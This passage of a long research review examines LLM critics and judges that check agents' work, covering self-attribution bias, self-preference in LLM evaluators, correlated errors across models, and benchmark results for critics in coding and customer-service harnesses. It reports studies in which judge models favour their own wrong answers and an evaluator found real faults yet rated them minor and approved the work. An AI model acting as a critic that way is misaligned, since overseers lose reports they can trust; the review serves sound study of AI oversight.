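| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Repeating a claim also draws the agent's attention to it, so the gains could come from the repetition rather than the label. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems. The agent flagged the claim 70.0% of the time when the copy was marked as memory, but only 23.3% of the time when it was repeated inside the agent's own reasoning. When the agent was instead warned that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell from 16.7% to 3.3%.

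In another of their controls, the role label itself seemed to matter less. The agent flagged the claim 33.3% of the time when it was in plain brackets and 30.0% of the time when it was in a system message under a meaningless tag. The word "memory" accounted for most of the difference, perhaps because it turned the claim into something the agent could refer to. A switch between "mine" and "someone else's" is therefore too simple an explanation for the whole effect.

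Relabelling had no significant effect on the final answers. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B was already right 76.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 70.0%, because both often worked out the correct value without mentioning the mistake. With the claim marked as memory, Llama named the error in 86.7% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 56.7%, though with 30 problems the drop from 70.0% could be chance. Relabelling would help a critic that has to report faults to another agent, but it might not help an actor that needs only the right answer.

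The researchers knew where the suspicious claim was because they had put it there, but in practice someone would have to find it before relabelling it.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

A paper from July 2026 claims to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, consider how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model continues to write. They summarise this in a number ρ, the spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing disturbance is multiplied each time the process repeats. According to their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's relative effect on the internal state, κ, is large enough:

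κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The two claims are inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ = 1.31 for Llama 3 8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13. Since κ cannot be negative, any word would remove the blind spot. They concede that the threshold imposes no constraint when ρ is 1 or more, but a blind spot exists only in those cases. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, before asserting that κ is above it.

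The reported data have a similar problem. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models before treatment, but another lists the same four at 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The theory also assumes that an external error enters the model as fixed text and an internal one does not, although Tsui inserted both as fixed text. Training data remains the better-supported explanation.

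### Whole documents in a new session

The experiments so far used short pieces of work and direct questions about them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary review, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the documents and reviewed them under four conditions. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found).

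| Reviewer's context | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session with the document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the document and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that the new session beat all three alternatives. The revised version no longer claims that it beat a single review in the same session, because the difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The new session came first in only one of three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody can now tell whether the model wrote them.

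The only remaining finding is that a review in a new session scored higher than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), and this comparison also has flaws. Reviews in the old session were written in Korean and those in new sessions in English, while the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions. The second reviewer in the old session could also see the first review. If it concentrated on points not yet mentioned, its score would drop even without any bias towards its own work.

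Planting errors may also have hidden part of a real effect, because the altered documents were no longer exactly what the model had written. Overall, this is weak evidence in either direction. More than 70% of the planted errors went undetected in every condition.

### What a fresh context repairs

Moving the work into a user turn of a new conversation removes the cue that the model produced it. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they report relatively easy to avoid this way. The harness can copy the whole transcript into the new conversation as material to examine, so the critic need not lose any information. In the refund example, the critic could still read the customer's complaint and the order record, but as documents in the request rather than as its own earlier turns.

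The cost depends on how much the critic has to read. A follow-up question can reuse computation that the provider has stored for the existing conversation, while a new conversation has none to reuse. Song puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens and the document to be reviewed at about 5,000, so a new session may be cheaper if the critic needs only the document. It will usually cost more if the critic needs the entire transcript.

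A fresh context cannot give the critic knowledge that the model lacks, and the small models' results on their own mistakes suggest that missing knowledge is often the larger problem.

The bias is mostly untested in long agent runs. Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that work over many turns, or what happens when a harness compacts the history into a summary. A hundred earlier steps towards the same goal might make the bias stronger than a single patch does. A summary might weaken it, if the model treats it as someone else's report. They also had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action on its own initiative, so it is uncertain how a critic would judge such an action in real use.

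A critic that starts in a fresh context no longer has one in the second round if the harness keeps its conversation open. Its context then contains its own critique, and it must judge a revision that follows its own advice. It might therefore approve the revision too readily, though this is also untested. Starting a new critic in each round would avoid that risk, but the new critic would not know its predecessor's objections unless the harness passed them on.

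## The same model as critic in a fresh context

A fresh context largely removes the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but the critic still has the same weights as the actor. It may rate the work too highly because the work reads like its own writing (self-preference), or miss a mistake because it would make the same one. Self-preference is hard to establish, since a strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better.

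### Recognising and preferring its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries of the same article, one its own and one by another model or a human. In separate prompts, they asked which summary it preferred and which it had written. The score is the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 means no preference on the first question or no recognition on the second.

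| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 clearly did both. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the order of the summaries often mattered more than their author. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

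Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 articles. Its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference score rose from 0.582 to 0.898, although they had not trained it on preference.

The control runs suggest that recognition and preference could rise and fall together even if neither caused the other. Training GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary lowered its recognition score on that dataset to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188. All the questions had the same format, with "1" or "2" as the answer, so the model may have kept answering the question it was trained on, whatever the prompt asked.

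Swapping the labels that identify each summary's author is a more direct test. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89, so GPT-4 still mostly preferred its own summaries when the prompt credited them to someone else.

The experiment did not control for quality, so none of this shows that the preference was undeserved. Panickssery and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence, based on adding the score GPT-4 gives its own summaries against GPT-3.5's to the score GPT-3.5 gives its own against GPT-4's. If the two models agreed about quality, the scores would add up to exactly 1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, would add up to 1.1. The actual sums were above 1, so at least part of the time both models preferred their own summaries.

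### Familiar text

One way to control for quality is to compare a model's judgments with human votes. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) did this with Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its reply, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.4%) where they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested, three of which slightly undervalued their own replies.

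In one of the disputed cases, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, as judge, chose its own reply. Many of the 278 cases may have been matters of taste like this one, and a judge without favouritism could also have missed what the voters disliked.

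Nobody had told the judges which replies were theirs, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for a property of the text that might explain the bias. They chose perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | all the text before it))

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. A model usually has low perplexity on its own output, since it generates text by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability.

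Four of the six open models the researchers tested favoured the reply with the lower perplexity more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most of the judges treated their own replies much like other replies. If low perplexity causes the bias, a fresh context will not remove it, because the same weights will still assign the text low perplexity. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

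### Favour within model families

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a critic might also favour its relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy. Three trained annotators rated the same answers. A regression then split each model's rating into parts:

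judge's score = judge's general leniency + weight × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for relatives' answers

If a judge scores its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40, and people rated the two answers equally, the bonus is 0.25. A further term allows for differences between the six qualities.

The real bonuses were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus of about 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from other model families.

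Noise in the human ratings could account for part of the bonus. If the annotators miss a real difference in quality that the judge detects, the regression attributes it to favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate their estimates.

The bonus of 0.02 is a shift in an average rating, while Wataoka and colleagues' 0.52 is a difference between two rates of agreement. Both can hold because a tiny shift in rating is enough to change the choice between two nearly equal replies. Such a shift affects the decisions of a harness that accepts anything above a fixed score only when the work is close to the threshold, but it may often affect those of a harness that has the critic choose between candidates.

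Detailed criteria may not prevent the bias either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites recent work that found that judges favored models from their own family even when grading with a rubric.

### When the preference is justified

Tasks with known answers help separate bias from good judgment. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 open models on MATH500, on 1,000 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge) and on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. Each judge compared its own answer with those of seven other models, in both orders, and could declare a tie.

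They report how often the judge preferred its own answer. For pairs in which exactly one answer was right, they also report how often the judge was correct when it preferred its own answer, and how often it preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong.

| Judge and test | Preferred its own answer | Preference for itself was correct | Preferred its own wrong answer to a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
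| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 are consistent if the model is seldom wrong, because it can then be right in most of the cases where it prefers its own answer and still prefer most of its own wrong answers. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the model's own answer is right 960 times and wrong 40 times. If it prefers its own answer in 900 of the 960 cases and in 30 of the 40, then 97% of its preferences for itself are correct (900 of 930), but it has also preferred 75% of its own wrong answers (30 of 40).

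The second of these figures matters more for a critic, because the critic's job in the harness is to catch the actor's errors, though the first might be reassuring for a leaderboard. The second figure plays the same role as the false acceptance rate b, although choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone.

The 86.2% average is probably too high, because it weights all seven opponents equally. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but most of these were weak models that it seldom lost to, so those rates come from few cases. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, it did so 53.3% and 50.0% of the time.

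Chen and colleagues also conclude that better problem-solvers are better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. Part of this correlation follows from the study's design, because a judge that always chose its own answer would score well if that answer was usually the correct one of the two. Against Mistral 7B on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B judged correctly 98.8% of the time, although it never chose Mistral's answer when Mistral was right and it was wrong.

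### Another model's mistake as a control

A judge may also back its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. If it could not solve the problem, it may be unable to recognise anyone's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with an added control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the extra support the judge gives its own mistake:

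excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

| Judge and test | Cases | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
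| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, adding the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 had shown the clearest self-preference in the summary experiment, but it supported its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior. A real bias remained in some of the larger models, notably the Qwen2.5 family, and on some open-ended tasks, such as following instructions.

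This mostly rules out favouritism, but the models can still be poor critics. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong MMLU answers 65.4% of the vote, and would have given another model's wrong answers roughly 42%. Pairing this critic with a different actor would remove the 23 extra points, but wrong answers would still get roughly 42% of the vote. The same change would not help Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems.

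That comparison is slightly unfair to mixed pairs, though, because the control uses only questions that both models got wrong. In practice, a different actor would also fail on questions that the critic can solve, and the critic should do better on those. The size of this advantage depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### Errors that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

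The Helm questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. To compare the two, one can rescale agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

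This gives 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. According to the published regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors on Helm, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. In an extreme case, a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although no public statement connects them.

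*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a finer measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives every option. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will be marked wrong together for choosing the right option, and such questions make up a growing share of their errors as they improve. Some wrong options also look plausible to everybody. Agreement above the rate expected from random guessing therefore does not prove that two models learned the same falsehood from the same data.

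For a critic that checks an answer by solving the problem itself, the effect on the false acceptance rate is easy to work out:

b = P(critic also wrong | actor wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

If the critic also fails on 70% of the questions the actor got wrong, and their wrong answers match only by chance, a third of the time, the critic accepts 23% of the actor's wrong answers (b = 0.23). If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the average on Helm, b rises to 0.42. For an actor that is right 60% of the time and a critic that accepts 90% of right answers, this increase lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 85% to 76%.

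Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was often larger for models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

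Using a critic from another developer therefore helps less than one might expect, particularly if both models are strong. A weaker critic from another developer may share fewer errors with the actor, but it will also reject correct answers that it cannot follow.

### The generation–verification gap

A critic does not have to solve the problem again, however. If checking an answer is easier than finding it, a model can detect errors that it makes as an actor. Researchers call this advantage the generation–verification gap. To measure it, they have a model write many solutions, let the same model judge them, and keep only those it rates highly:

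gap = accuracy of the solutions kept − accuracy of all the solutions

When the critic only accepts or rejects, this gap is Lu and colleagues' verifier gain with one model as both actor and critic. If the gap is negative, the model rejects a larger share of correct solutions than of incorrect ones.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this for many open models. These are its results for five sizes of Qwen1.5 on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, given as relative gaps in percent, which do not translate directly into points of accuracy.

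| Model size (parameters) | Multiple-choice verdict | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | +7.46 | +3.98 | +1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | +1.79 | +1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | +3.07 | +1.84 |
| 72 billion | +4.61 | +3.43 | +2.47 |

The smallest model gained nothing from judging its own work. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, with the same weights and problems, whether filtering helped or hurt depended on how the model gave its verdict. Immediate verdicts produced both the best and the worst results in the table, while reasoning before the verdict gave smaller but steadier gains.

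Chen and colleagues also found that models favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before judging. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong answer to a right one 56.9% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 19.3% of the time when it reasoned first. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 34.3% to 21.2%. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit became inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference after reasoning. Both results can hold if reasoning makes a judge less likely to accept wrong answers from any model, including itself. The critic would then become more useful even if its self-preference beyond the control stayed the same or grew.

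The reductions were smaller on MMLU than on maths and code, which fits the idea that a gap depends on what there is to check. A model can check a solution to a logical formula by substituting it in, and it can rework a line of algebra, but a date such as "1912" gives it no steps to rework. A model that remembered the wrong year will probably remember it again. This may be why CRITIC, without its search tool, barely improved ChatGPT's answers to trivia questions.

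Even a large gap helps only with problems that the model solves some of the time. If it never solves a problem, the right answer has to come from another model or from outside information.

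## Separate critics in working agents: the measured results

A working agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so a critic has more chances to help or interfere than it would on a single maths problem. The clearest measurements come from customer service, where a benchmark can check the final records, and programming, where it can run hidden tests.

### Checking actions against company policy

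Jiang and colleagues, at Amazon, built their critic for agents that get only one attempt with each customer. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with customers of a shop and an airline. The agent succeeds if the company's records end up in the correct state. Claude Sonnet 4 is the actor. The critic checks only actions that change a record, and it reads only the policy and the conversation, which the actor also has.

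In one conversation, a passenger wanted a nonstop flight and a refund for a checked bag. The actor was about to process the change with a travel certificate. The critic objected that the policy makes certificates non-refundable, and the actor sent the $61 refund to the passenger's gift card instead.

The second benchmark, UserBench, is about travel planning. The agent has to find out what a user wants and recommend one option for each of two parts of a trip, such as a flight and an apartment. The cheapest option that meets all the user's preferences scores 1, a more expensive one that also meets them scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0. These are averages over five runs of every task:

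| Critic | Shop (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | τ-bench average | UserBench score (255 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.4% | 60.0% | 0.328 |
| The actor reviews its own proposal, as in CRITIC | 70.6% | 52.0% | 61.3% | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 49.2% | 61.0% | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 52.8% | 62.5% | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 52.8% | 63.2% | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 54.0% | 65.3% | 0.388 |
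| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 54.4% | 65.5% | 0.418 |

Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the differences they report are small. Each setup was run five times on 50 airline tasks, for 250 attempts. The actor succeeded 126 times on its own and 132 times with the Qwen3-8B critic, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The loss of three successes with Claude as the critic could easily be chance too.

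The shop results are firmer. Out of 575 attempts, successes rose from 400 to 423 with Qwen3-8B as the critic and to 440 with Qwen3-32B. The gain with Qwen3-32B is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6. All three untrained Qwen critics also raised the score in both τ-bench domains and at all three difficulty levels of UserBench, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

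No baseline gave the actor extra computation equal to what the critic used. The closest is the second row of the table, where Claude reviewed its own proposals at the same points in the conversation and could also revise once. With the separate Qwen3-8B critic instead, the τ-bench score was 1.9 points higher. This difference may overstate the benefit of a separate critic, because the self-review relied on worked examples that Jiang and colleagues found hard to write for long conversations.

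Some of the gain on UserBench may come from better instructions. The actor kept the benchmark's standard prompt, while the critic was instructed to look for the cheapest suitable option and for preferences the actor had not asked about, which nearly matches the scoring rules. The actor should have had the same instructions, according to the checklist by Kamoi and colleagues.

Surprisingly, Claude was a worse critic than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model that generates well does not necessarily supervise well. Another possible explanation is that Claude was checking its own work and made the same errors as critic. Without counts of how often each critic objected to valid actions, it is unclear whether Claude accepted too many invalid actions or objected to too many valid ones.

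*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that higher-tier models in both the GPT and Claude families were more accurate critics of a robot's actions. But that experiment compared the critics' verdicts with human labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured whether the actor did better afterwards.

They made the fine-tuned version by training Qwen3-8B on its own comments from conversations in which its objections had helped Claude complete a task that Claude alone often failed. This raised the τ-bench average by 2.3 points and the UserBench score by 0.038, making the 8B critic about as good as the untrained 32B one on τ-bench and better on UserBench. They tried several learning rates and training lengths but do not describe a separate set of tasks for choosing among them, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

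Averages also don't show how consistent an agent is, so *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-calling agents and critics for similar tasks, also reports how often an agent completes the same task in all four runs. On airline and telecom tasks, a trained 8B actor with a trained 8B critic beat the untrained model both on this measure and on single runs. Training changed both the actor and the critic, so the result doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

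### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's coding harness gives its critic, the evaluator, much more to do. A planner first expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then builds the application one feature at a time. The generator and the evaluator agree on detailed criteria beforehand, including 27 for a game's level editor alone. The evaluator tries out the feature in a browser, then grades its depth, functionality, design and code. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the generator must fix the feature.

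Rajasekaran asked a single agent and the harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The harness produced a game he could play, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump over. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

That comparison provides little evidence about the evaluator by itself. The harness had a far larger budget than the single agent, and it was building a more ambitious program because its planner had turned the one-sentence request into 16 features. Rajasekaran did not give the single agent that specification.

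The evaluator was also a poor critic at first. In early runs, it found real faults, then rated them as minor and approved the work. It tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Even after Rajasekaran tuned its prompt, it missed faults in features that took many clicks to reach.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to split the work into features, and Rajasekaran moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He asked for a program for recording and composing music, which took about four hours and cost $124 to build. The evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button changed state without recording anything.

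On other tasks, though, Opus 4.6 reliably did alone what Opus 4.5 had needed the evaluator for, so the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead". The break-even condition predicts this when the actor's baseline rises and the critic stays the same. These are the developer's own case studies, without repeated trials or independent graders, and Anthropic has since replaced both models. They describe how such a critic fails and how a developer can improve it, but they do not measure its effect.

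### Critics that interrupt coding agents

Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled experiment in *Opera*. The critic reads a coding agent's commands and their output, but cannot run anything itself. It reviews the work every 5 turns (every 10 on the longest tasks), and when the agent gets stuck, repeats itself or claims to be finished. It can either stay silent or describe one problem, the evidence for it, the change needed and how to check that the problem is gone.

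Before a critique reaches the actor, a second call to the critic's model audits it and either accepts or rejects it. Another audit decides whether the actor has really solved the problem. Mei and colleagues tested the system with these audits and without them, using Qwen3.8-27B as the actor and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. The figures are the mean percentage of tasks solved in three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

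| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 32.4 ± 1.0 |
| Critic without audits | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 78.3 ± 2.1 | 36.9 ± 1.8 |
| Critic with audits | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 79.3 ± 3.5 | 41.3 ± 3.1 |

The gains of about seven tasks on Terminal-Bench and about ten on DeepSWE are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain of four tasks on SWE-Bench Pro is less certain. Without the audits, the improvement shrank by two thirds on Terminal-Bench and by half on DeepSWE, so many of the unfiltered critiques were probably useless or harmful. Opera also outscored four earlier critics on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.6 to 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs.

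GPT-5.6 Sol is presumably the stronger model and might have solved many of these tasks by itself, so the results with the actor's own model as critic are more informative. In that setup, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE. Mei and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from reviewing at the right time and following up, which helps a model use knowledge it already has. They acknowledge that the critic's extra computation could also explain part of the benefit.

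A weaker actor, Qwen3.5-9B, gained at least 12.4 points on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic, but at most 2.7 when it was its own critic. On DeepSWE it solved no tasks with any critic. Among the actors that solved tasks, critics turned more failures into successes for the stronger ones, but also more successes into failures, perhaps because stronger actors follow advice more readily, whether good or bad.

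A critic can be far smaller than the actor if its developers train it for the job. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small Qwen3 models to comment on a coding agent's progress every 5 or 10 steps. The critics were to give only general direction, such as trying another approach after repeated failures, and leave the code to the actor. These are the percentages of 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified that six actors resolved:

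| Actor | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

Each actor's best result with a critic was significantly higher than its score without one. The untrained 4B critic made little difference to three of the actors and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. Untrained critics can give bad advice. Of the 354 errors that an untrained 8B critic reported, 330 were supposed failures to verify the work, for which it recommended running a test script. It also invented commands in 19.3% of its outputs.

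Some of the improvement came from getting the actor to finish. Working alone, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch within the 150-step limit in 36.0% of runs, compared with 70.4% with the untrained critic and 83.4% with the trained 8B critic. The critic's messages included a reminder when the limit approached, which a harness could send without any critic. Higher submission rates don't explain all of the improvement, though, because Qwen3-32B resolved more issues with the trained critics while submitting fewer patches.

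For each combination, Gandhi and colleagues reported the better result from intervals of 5 and 10 steps, which makes the gains look slightly larger. The training tasks also used different issues from the test but came from the same repositories. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the 8B critic raised each of the two Qwen actors' scores by 2 points, or six issues.

Another experiment in the same study paired Qwen3-32B with a strong critic, Claude Opus 4.6. The actor's score rose from 8.8% to 26.8% when Opus was told to give only general direction, and to 40.6% when it could suggest specific commands and code. In a sample of 50 issues reviewed every five steps with the prompt that allowed code, 23 of the submitted patches had more than 30% of their lines copied directly from the critic. With the stricter prompt, only one did. A strong critic that may write code is doing part of the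 actor's job, so its results are weak evidence of the value of criticism unless the experiment also measures how well the critic solves the tasks alone.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

These critics all explained their objections. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic that only predicted whether the agent would fail. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or told the agent that it was likely to fail. The harness could intervene up to three times per task.

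The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks. But on most benchmarks, acting on its predictions lowered the success rate. The table gives each agent's average success rate without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA (100 questions) | GAIA (30 general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (202 household tasks) |
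|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

A critic that runs at every step has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly predicts failure at 5% of the steps in runs that would otherwise succeed. Over 15 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The harm this does depends on the agent. Interventions mostly left GLM-4.7's behavior unchanged, but they ruined about seven of MiniMax-M2.1's runs for each one they rescued.

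Vasudev and colleagues use the same accounting as the break-even condition, with recoveries in place of corrections and disruptions in place of corruptions. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and the interventions recovered about 12% of its failures and disrupted about 56% of its successes. The expected change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, which is positive only because there were so few successes to disrupt.

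They recommend such a pilot before putting a critic into use. It is an inexpensive way to detect a severe failure like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it can't measure small effects, because about five successes in each run of 50 tasks give only a very rough estimate of the disruption rate. They calculate that even perfect prediction of failure would have gained at most 4 to 8 points, so a more accurate critic would not have solved the problem.

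### Choosing among finished patches

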